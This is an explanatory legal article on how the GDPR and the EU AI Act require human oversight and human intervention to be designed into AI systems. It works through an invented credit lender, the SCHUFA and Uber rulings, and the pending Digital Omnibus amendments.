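# Building human oversight and intervention into AI systems under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

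## The two laws, whom they bind and what "by design" means

Companies and public bodies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. In the European Union, two laws require that people can step in. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of information about people. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, regulates AI systems as products, much as older laws regulate lifts or toys. Each law contains a duty that starts at the design stage, because a person who steps in later can only work with the information, controls and time that the design allows.

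The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a salary or a record of missed payments. Most of the duties fall on the controller. Chapter I, *General provisions*, defines the controller as the person or body that "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data", alone or with others. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting them to erasing them. A processor, such as a company that hosts a bank's customer records, handles the data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR calls the person whom the data describe the "data subject". "Affected person" is the wider term for anyone about whom an organisation makes a decision.

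The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions (reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). It uses different roles from the GDPR. The provider builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name or trademark. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The heavier duties, including human oversight, concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product regulated by EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring.

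Fazlioglu (2026) argues in *EU AI Act* that the laws differ because the AI Act is a product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. This explains most of how the two laws assign duties. Product law binds the maker, who determines what the product can do, while data protection law binds whoever decides to use people's data, whether or not that organisation wrote any of the software.

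Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 by the EU regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, except through two narrow provisions on using sensitive data to find and correct bias and using personal data in supervised test environments. An organisation that falls under both laws must therefore satisfy both, and a system that passes every check under the AI Act can still leave its user in breach of the GDPR. The details of how the duties fit together are not settled. Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* in June 2026 that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, were preparing joint guidelines, with a final version possible by the end of the year.

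### The example: a lender with more refusals than its staff can examine

The example from here on is an invented lender that receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month. It bought a scoring model from a software company, and the model recommends refusing 3,000 of the applications. 300 of those recommendations are wrong, meaning that the applicant met the lender's own criteria, but nobody at the lender knows which 300. Its staff can examine 1,000 cases a month properly, which takes about 333 hours at 20 minutes each.

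Examining every recommended refusal properly would take 1,000 hours, three times what the lender has. If staff spread their 333 hours over all 3,000 refusals, each case gets 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If they properly examine 1,000 refusals picked at random, they will see on average 100 of the 300 wrong ones and miss the other 200. Someone has to choose between these approaches or find a better one, and the software has to support that choice.

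Both laws apply to this lender. Incomes, debts and repayment histories are personal data, and the lender decides why and how to use them, so it is the controller under the GDPR. Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk any system intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes credit scoring that denies people the opportunity to obtain a loan among its examples of high-risk uses, and Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, gives its members the same interpretation in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Credit scoring is profiling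 because it is an automated evaluation of someone's economic situation.

The credit entry in Annex III and the GDPR both concern natural persons. A model that scores only limited companies therefore falls outside the credit entry and largely outside the GDPR, though the GDPR still applies to data about a director or guarantor. Sole traders are natural persons, so a small-business lender can easily have some customers who are covered and others who are not.

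### The controller's duty: Article 25 GDPR

Article 25(1) GDPR requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into effect and protect people's rights. The duty applies both when the controller determines the means of processing and during the processing itself. The idea predates the GDPR. Bygrave (2017) points out in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that the preamble to the earlier Data Protection Directive already mentioned taking measures when the system is designed, but that the Directive had no exact equivalent of Article 25 and its similar provisions focused heavily on security.

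The fullest official reading of Article 25 is the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The guidelines interpret the "means" of processing as ranging from the general to the detailed, including "the architecture, procedures, protocols, layout and appearance". On this reading, Article 25 covers the arrangement of a reviewer's screen and the rule that decides which refusals go to a person. The guidelines also count the time of procuring software as part of the time when the controller determines the means, which is important for organisations that buy their systems. Our lender never designed a scoring model, but the duty already applied while it drew up requirements, compared products and signed a contract. It therefore needed to ask before signing whether staff could reverse a recommendation.

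Article 25 does not mention human review, so its link to human oversight has to be inferred. The measures it requires must protect the rights of data subjects. The EDPB adds that the controller should build in effective ways of protecting the rights in Chapter III of the GDPR. That chapter contains Article 22, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and makes human intervention a safeguard. A lender that owes its applicants human intervention must therefore design its processing so that this is possible in practice. The EDPB's examples of suitable measures include "enabling data subjects to intervene in the processing", as well as simpler ones such as basic staff training.

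Article 25 sets a standard of effectiveness but does not prescribe particular measures. Each measure should produce its intended result, and the controller should be able to demonstrate that it does. The EDPB suggests indicators such as the percentage of false positives or false negatives, the fall in complaints, or the time taken to respond when people exercise their rights. For the lender, an obvious indicator is the share of refusals that turn out to be wrong (300 in 3,000, or 10%) and how far human review reduces it. Alternatively, the controller can explain why it chose its measures, which is much easier but much less convincing for a review procedure that handles thousands of cases.

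The controller may take into account cost, the state of the art and the risks to people. According to the EDPB, cost can guide the choice between effective measures but does not justify taking none. The lender may choose a cheaper way of finding the 300 wrong refusals, but it cannot use cost as a reason not to look for them.

Because the second moment is during the processing, a controller cannot treat the design as finished. The EDPB expects regular reviews, because the risks and the available technology change. A procedure that caught most errors when the model was new may catch few after the mix of applicants has shifted.

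### The provider's duty: Article 14(3) of the AI Act

The design duty in Article 14 of the AI Act applies instead to high-risk AI systems. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers must be able to do, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it.

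Paragraph 3 sets out how the provider gets there. The oversight measures must match the risks of the system, its level of autonomy and the context of its use, and they may take either or both of two forms:

- measures that the provider identifies and, when technically feasible, builds into the system before placing it on the market or putting it into service;
- measures that the provider identifies before that point and that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out.

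In the lender's scoring system, a built-in measure might be a control that lets staff reverse a recommended refusal, or a screen that shows the figures behind the score. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a trained member of staff spends at least 20 minutes on each refusal close to the cut-off score. The lender carries out that rule, but the software company, as provider, must devise it before the first sale, which means working out how staff at unfamiliar lenders could oversee its product.

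The phrase "either one or both" in paragraph 3 is better read as leaving the provider free to divide the measures between software and office procedure, provided that the system it delivers can be overseen effectively. Read alone, the phrase would let a provider build nothing and supply only written advice. That reading is hard to square with the rest of the article, since paragraph 1 concerns the design of the system itself and written advice does not give an overseer a working way to halt it.

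Under the GDPR, "by design" refers to the design of the processing, which includes the lender's software, staffing, working hours and letters to applicants. Under the AI Act, it refers to the design of the system as the provider delivers it, together with the measures the provider recommends for its use.

### The gap between the builder and the controller

The company that designs the software usually has the most say over what a reviewer can see and do, but the GDPR barely regulates it as a designer. Recital 78, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says only that producers of software "should be encouraged to take into account the right to data protection", and the EDPB confirms that Article 25 does not directly address them. The company may well be the controller for training the model if it used real borrowers' records for its own purposes, because it decided why and how to use them,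 but that does not make it the controller of the lender's refusals.

The position under the AI Act is almost the reverse. The software company must design for oversight even if it never receives an applicant's file. But it does not hire the lender's reviewers or set their targets, and it will not know that they have 333 hours a month unless someone tells it.

Oversight can fail because of the software or because of the lender's staffing. If the software shows staff a score and the word "refuse", with no access to the application behind it, the lender cannot examine cases properly. The lender still answers for this under the GDPR, because it chose the product. If the software is excellent and the provider's instructions call for a 20-minute examination of every recommended refusal, the provider has done its part, at least on paper. But the lender would need 1,000 staff hours a month to follow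 those instructions and has only a third of that, which it should have learned before signing. It can hire more staff, buy a system with other oversight measures, or find a way to have the model recommend fewer refusals.

One of the two documents that connect the provider and the deployer is the instructions for use, which Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply with a high-risk system. They must cover, among other things, the system's capabilities and limits, its level of accuracy and the human oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own resources for that oversight.

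The other document is the purchase contract. The AI Act does not oblige a provider and a deployer to agree on anything in writing about oversight. The GDPR does require a written contract, but only where the software company acts as a processor, for example because it hosts the model and scores applicants on the lender's behalf. Otherwise, the terms depend on what the lender thinks to ask for and can obtain. A careful lender would want access to the data behind each recommendation, accuracy figures for applicants like its own, and notice before the provider changes the model. It would also want to know what staffing the provider assumed when it wrote the instructions.

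A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but the GDPR makes no exception for that. The EDPB tells controllers that use off-the-shelf software to assess the product's risks and switch off functions that lack a legal basis or do not fit the purpose. Standards and codes of conduct can help a controller choose its measures, but it still has to verify that those measures suit its own processing. A provider's declaration that its system conforms to the AI Act is useful to the lender only as evidence. If no adjustment makes the product suitable, the lender has to buy a different one.

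### When a deployer becomes a provider

The gap closes when one organisation holds all the roles. That happens most simply when the lender builds its own model and puts it into service for its own use, since the AI Act's definition of a provider does not depend on selling anything. It can also happen to a lender that thought it was only a customer. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act (unrelated to Article 25 GDPR, despite the number) a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

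- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the model on the lender's own loan book without the provider's involvement may well be a substantial modification, but moving the cut-off score within a range the provider foresaw is not.

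The change of purpose is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the lender subscribes to a general-purpose AI model to summarise documents, and a manager starts asking it to grade applicants. The lender has now turned the model into a credit scoring system and must meet the design duties of Article 14, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

| Arrangement | Software company | Lender |
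|---|---|---|
| Lender buys the scoring system and runs it on its own computers | Provider | Deployer and controller |
| Software company hosts the system and scores applicants for the lender | Provider and processor | Deployer and controller |
| Lender substantially modifies the system, or turns a general tool into a scoring system | Initial provider, with a duty to cooperate in most cases | Provider, deployer and controller |
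| Lender builds its own system | No role | Provider, deployer and controller |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, as adopted by the European Union, spells out the initial provider's duty to cooperate closely with the new provider. This includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. The duty does not apply if the initial provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose tools have a strong reason to include this restriction in their terms, and the manager in the example would then not be entitled to this help.

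The Omnibus also reworded a duty that applies earlier in the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply it with models, tools or components must set out in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Breaches of either duty now fall under Article 99(4) of the Act, which sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. A scoring company that builds on someone else's model can therefore insist on learning how that model fails. Its customer, the lender, benefits only if the company includes that information in the instructions for use.

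### When the duties apply

The GDPR's duties apply now, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them days before that date. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, lists the Omnibus as in force, under the title Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

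The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the lender's scoring model, and 2 August 2028 for systems in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also shows these dates. The postponement covers the instructions for use, the design duty, the deployer's duties and the rules on changing roles. The legislators said they postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A separate proposal, known simply as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. In late October 2026, Fazlioglu described it as still going through the legislative process.

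Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether the human fallback behind an AI system is real. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has an interest in such contracts, but is right about the AI Act, because no provider can breach Article 14 before then. The claim goes too far for a lender, though, since a data protection authority can already ask how the lender's reviewers work.

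Under Article 111(2), the AI Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals to the Omnibus, what counts is when the first unit of a given type and model was placed on the market. If the software company lawfully sold its scoring system to one lender in 2026, it may keep selling that system to others in 2028 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

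The threshold for a significant change will matter a great deal for regularly retrained models. The AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which is measured against the system's original conformity assessment, but a system sold before the deadline may never have had one.

The GDPR contains no comparable exemption. The EDPB applies Article 25 even to systems designed before the GDPR existed, and expects controllers to review and maintain them. A lender that still runs a 2026 scoring system in 2029 may be using a product that never had to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, while owing its applicants the same protection by design as a lender that bought a new system.

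## Human intervention under the GDPR: when a decision counts as solely automated

A data protection authority can already enforce Article 22 GDPR against the lender. Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject to" decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This rule does not cover a refusal that a competent employee has really considered. If nobody has considered the refusal, the lender needs one of three exceptions and usually has to offer human intervention afterwards.

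A person can therefore be involved before the decision, which keeps it outside Article 22, or after it, as a safeguard. The lender needs software and staffing for both, because its staff cannot properly examine every refusal beforehand.

### The elements of a solely automated decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the word broadly. A decision's effects are usually easier to establish. Ending a contract or denying a welfare benefit has legal effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the rule covers, so all 3,000 of the lender's monthly refusals have serious enough effects. Choosing which savings account to advertise to a customer normally does not have such effects.

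Most disputes are about the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities interpreted it in guidelines that they revised in February 2018 and the EDPB later endorsed. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, reproduces the central passages in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. It is not solely automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. The AEPD adds an example from the British regulator, in which software monitors a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift from those data, without anyone making a decision about the individual worker.

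Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so a lender cannot treat all its lending decisions as involving people just because it has a review team. If staff properly examine 1,000 of the 3,000 recommended refusals and the software sends out the other 2,000, those 2,000 are solely automated decisions. Spreading the same 333 hours of review over all 3,000 could leave the lender worse off, because an authority might find that 6 minutes and 40 seconds was too little for any of them.

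### A prohibition or a right that people must invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about what a "right not to be subject" to something means. On one reading, it works like the right to object to direct marketing, so the lender may automate every refusal until an applicant objects. The wording supports this reading, as does the article's place in Chapter III, among rights that people mostly exercise by asking. On the other reading, it is a prohibition that binds the lender whether or not anyone asks.

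The exceptions fit the prohibition reading better. One is explicit consent, which a controller would hardly need for something it could do anyway until someone objected. In practice, applicants would also seldom know that they had something to object to, because they rarely know whether anyone looked at their file. The 2018 guidelines adopted the prohibition reading. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also describes the current law as "a general ban".

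In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The lender's 2,000 unexamined refusals therefore need to fall under an exception from the start, even if no applicant complains.

### The exceptions, the safeguards and sensitive data

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations:

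- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The lender would probably try the contract exception first. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly. Under them, the exception fails if an effective and less intrusive method exists, although sheer volume can make routine human involvement impractical. The lender would need another 667 staff hours a month, or roughly four full-time employees. An authority could reasonably answer that a company that receives 10,000 loan applications a month can hire four people. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day would have a better argument.

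Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show if the lender offers loans only to people who agree that software alone may refuse them. Applicants would have a more genuine choice between an automated answer within minutes and an employee's answer within days. But the software would then need a second route for applications, and the lender would need enough staff to decide the applications sent that way.

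When a controller relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires suitable safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. The lender must reserve time for requests for human intervention. If it uses all 333 hours to examine 1,000 refusals in advance, it will have no time left to answer them. If one in ten of the applicants refused without an examination asks for one, the lender could examine about 780 refusals in advance and would need the remaining time, enough for about 220 examinations, to answer those requests.

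Even when an exception applies, Article 22(4) prohibits basing the decision on the special categories of data in Article 9(1), such as health, ethnic origin, religious belief or trade union membership. Such data may be used only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

Lenders can breach this limit without asking for sensitive information. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that the special categories include data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts. A list of bank transactions can show payments to a clinic, a church or a union. A lender that uses such lists in automated decisions should first remove those entries, or have the model use totals from which nobody could infer them.

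### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses people's data to calculate how likely they are to meet their payment commitments, and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, named only as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

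OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner took no action, and OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. The Wiesbaden court noted that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court answered yes in case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. A credit agency makes a solely automated decision when it automatically generates a person's score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would escape Article 22, and applicants could not obtain an explanation from the only organisation able to give one, since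 the bank usually doesn't know how the score was produced.

An agency in SCHUFA's position now needs its own exception. It normally has no contract with the people it scores and has not asked for their consent. It could argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough, because Article 22(2) refers to a contract with "a" data controller, but the safer basis is a law that authorises scoring. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly did so. Unless that law provides other safeguards, the agency must also be able to offer human intervention in the score. For this it needs employees who can open a file, correct a wrong entry and have the score recalculated, and a way to send the new score to the bank.

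An agency's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. A score is a decision if a bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, but the same score may be only information if the bank gives it modest weight alongside income and existing debts. The Court gave no percentage for where the line falls. An agency can ask its customers how often a low score leads to a refusal, require them by contract to consider other facts, and supply the main reasons with the score, though it cannot make the bank's staff read those reasons.

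SCHUFA concerned two separate controllers, as the AEPD notes in its summary of the ruling. In the lender's example, by contrast, the lender is the controller for both the score and the refusal if the software company sells it a model or runs the model on its instructions as a processor. The software company's position would be closer to SCHUFA's if it pooled borrowers' data for its own purposes and sold scores to several lenders.

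The same reasoning seems to apply when a lender uses its own model, though the Court did not rule on this. If an outside score counts as a decision because the lender draws strongly on it, a recommendation from the lender's own model should arguably count too. Having an employee sign off at the end may therefore not be enough to stop the decision being solely automated if that employee almost always follows the model.

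### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

Under the basic test in the 2018 guidelines, the person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make "a token gesture". The controller should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in its data protection impact assessment (the risk analysis that Article 35 GDPR requires for high-risk processing).

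Two national authorities have set this out in more detail. The AEPD assesses a reviewer's authority, training, independence and means, including time. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), put a longer tool out for consultation in March 2025. The AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and the governance around them. It contains questions for the people who design a review procedure, but is expressly not a checklist. It mainly concerns human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22, but the AP considers the same components relevant to human intervention after an automated decision.

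Authority means that the reviewer can change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole file containing an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement adds no human oversight. Reviewers must also be free to use their authority in practice. The AEPD asks whether the organisation limits how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, whether disputing one has unpleasant consequences, and whether reviewers hesitate because their employer has invested heavily in the system. The AP describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. At the lender, a target for the share of recommendations that staff confirm would similarly weaken reviewers' authority.

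The reviewer's competence has to fit the decision. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional from the relevant specialty. A loan reviewer needs to understand household finances, the model's known weaknesses, and people's tendency to trust its output too readily (automation bias).

The AP says that reviewers should be able to consider information the algorithm did not use, and that if they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In its examples, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and software flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late after a dentist's appointment. A reviewer can spot each of these problems quickly, but only if they can see the underlying data and are allowed to make a phone call. The AP would still limit this freedom, because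 using more information can be more intrusive and reviewers have biases of their own.

As an example of too little time for review, the AEPD describes a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which comes to 21 pages a minute. It also asks whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect. If software refuses a passenger at the boarding gate, a later review will not get that passenger on the flight. A loan refusal leaves more time for review, because the lender can usually hold the letter for a day.

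Neither authority sets a minimum review time or a share of recommendations that reviewers should reverse, and the guidance does not bind courts. A controller has to argue from its own process and figures.

### Three hard cases

**A clerk who confirms 200 refusals a day.** Suppose a clerk at the lender confirms 200 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day. That allows 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, compared with 20 minutes for a proper examination. At this rate, the clerk gets through all 3,000 in 15 working days. The clerk may be well trained and have full authority to overrule the model. Speed alone does not prove that the review is empty, because some files can be settled by a single fact. The results are better evidence. One in ten of the lender's recommended refusals is wrong, so the clerk meets about 20 wrong ones a day on average. If a month's records show no reversals, the clerk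 is hard to distinguish from the person in the guidelines who routinely applies profiles without influencing the result.

The lender should therefore have its software give each reviewer only as many cases as that person can examine, or 24 a day at 20 minutes each. The software should mark the rest as automated decisions and tell those applicants about their right to human intervention. If it recorded every click on "confirm" as a human decision, the lender would not see which decisions lacked a real review.

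**A reviewer who sees refusals only.** Suppose the reviewer has enough time and examines refusals carefully, while the software approves the other 7,000 applications without anyone looking. The reviewed refusals fall outside Article 22, but the approvals probably fall within it, because a loan contract has legal effects for the borrower. The text does not limit the article to unfavourable decisions, although some lawyers would. German law exempts insurers whose automated decisions grant what the customer asked for, which would be unnecessary if Article 22 did not cover favourable decisions.

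An approval can also do harm, for example if the borrower cannot repay the loan or the interest rate is high. The lender should therefore identify an exception for its approvals as well, and give approved applicants a way to reach a person. It should also add a sample of approvals to the reviewer's queue, because a reviewer who sees only refusals cannot notice that the model approved other applicants with the same income and debts.

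Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist risk team investigated such signals, and that two team members had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act, and treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

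On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than most, since two people had to approve each deactivation before it took effect. But the company lacked proof that they had influenced the outcome. Two courts reached different results on largely the same account of the process, which shows how much the result depends on the evidence a controller can produce. For the lender, this means keeping a record for each case of who examined it, what training that person had, which facts they looked at and why they agreed with the model. The rulings are also a reason to let the affected person respond before a serious decision takes effect, so that the reviewer can ask why a driver took an odd route or an applicant missed a payment.

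### The proposed amendment

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 19 November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend Article 22 in two ways, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The article would set out when controllers may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would also apply even if a person could take the decision instead.

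The first change is limited, because the Commission's text would still permit such decisions only in the same three situations. The second would matter a great deal to the lender, because an authority could no longer object that four more employees could do the work.

The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The lender's figures give this some support. Suppose it automated all 3,000 refusals and one in ten refused applicants asked for human intervention. Staff would examine 300 cases in 100 hours. If wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to ask than other refused applicants, staff would find about 30 of the 300 errors, compared with 100 if they examined 1,000 refusals at random. Reviewing refusals only on request would take less staff time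 and be easier to defend in law, but it would correct fewer mistakes.

The data protection authorities were more restrained in the joint opinion issued in February 2026 by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Addleshaw Goddard reports that they advised keeping the prohibition in principle and clarifying when a decision is necessary for a contract. The EDPB's press release, *Digital Omnibus*, lists Article 22 among the changes that need "fine-tuning", and its strongest criticism is of the proposed new definition of personal data.

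The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved back towards the existing wording. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. A later compromise text, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* of 21 May 2026, again begins with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. After SCHUFA, that wording amounts to a prohibition. But the accompanying recital retains much of the Commission's second change. Under the recital, a controller could automate a decision that a person could also take, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The draft also keeps the right to human intervention. A presidency note of 11 June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, lists no further changes to these provisions.

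The same drafts would extend Article 25 GDPR to processors, within the limits of their own obligations. A software company that hosts the lender's model would then also have a design duty under the GDPR, which would reduce the difference in legal duties between the company that builds a system and the controller responsible for it.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Member states may have changed the June wording by October, so anyone planning around the amendment should check the adopted mandate, document ST 14756/26.

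Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. The report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*. Members then tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone for its *Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Final negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does.

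Until they finish, the current Article 22 applies. A lender buying software now can safely invest in a working route to human intervention, because the Commission's proposal and the Council's drafts both keep that safeguard. Cutting back examinations before refusal in the hope of a looser contract exception would be risky.

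## Human oversight under the AI Act and how it differs from human intervention

Article 22 GDPR does not apply to a decision if a person is meaningfully involved in making it. The AI Act has no equivalent exception. A system intended for credit scoring is high-risk no matter how many people check its output, so it must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

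Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose is among the uses in Annex III, and involving a person doesn't change that purpose. The lender's software company therefore can't avoid Article 14 by writing in its manual that a loan officer makes every final decision. Bauer describes the draft more narrowly, as meaning that a system remains high-risk if the person involved cannot overturn its output. Under the draft, it remains high-risk even if that person can overturn every output.

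Human involvement matters only as evidence for the exemptions in Article 6(3). A provider may cite it to show, for example, that its system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But in the European Commission's view, a system that recommends a specific outcome in a case plays a decisive role, not a preparatory one. The lender's model would not qualify for an exemption in any case, because it profiles people. Another exemption covers systems that compare finished human decisions with earlier ones, as long as they don't replace or influence those decisions without "proper" human review. The reviewer must then consider both the system's finding and what the original decision-maker considered, and the system must flag the discrepancy and supply information about it.

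The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. In September, its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the text as a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) forecast a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding either. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

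### The five capacities in Article 14(4)

Human intervention under the GDPR concerns one decision about one person, whereas human oversight under the AI Act concerns a system in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer at the lender therefore has to watch the model as a whole as well as individual files. Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a way that makes them possible, so each ability depends on some property of the software or its documentation.

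Under point (a), overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. They therefore need documentation of its limits, such as lower accuracy for applicants with short credit histories, and a way to observe its overall behaviour. A screen that shows one application at a time is not enough, because each refusal may look plausible even if the share of applications that the model recommends refusing rises from 30% to 45% in a week.

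Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations to people who decide. Because awareness is a state of mind, it is harder to translate into a system property. At a minimum, the software should present a recommendation as something that may be wrong, and the documentation should show how often and for whom it is wrong. Awareness may not be enough. Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

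To interpret the output correctly, as point (c) requires, overseers need to know what it measures and have a way to relate it to the case. A loan officer may read a score of 70 as a 70% chance of repayment when the model only ranks applicants against each other. That officer will misjudge cases near the cut-off even if they read the file carefully.

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The output must therefore not be final, and staff at the lender must be able to decide an application without a score. An "override" button on the reviewer's screen has no effect if the loan software still rejects any contract with a score below the cut-off. An override must also correct everything that followed from the refusal, including the letter and the applicant's record.

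Finally, point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state. The provider has to build a stop control and decide what happens to unfinished cases. For the lender, a safe state would leave applications waiting for a person rather than refuse them all automatically.

### How much oversight is enough

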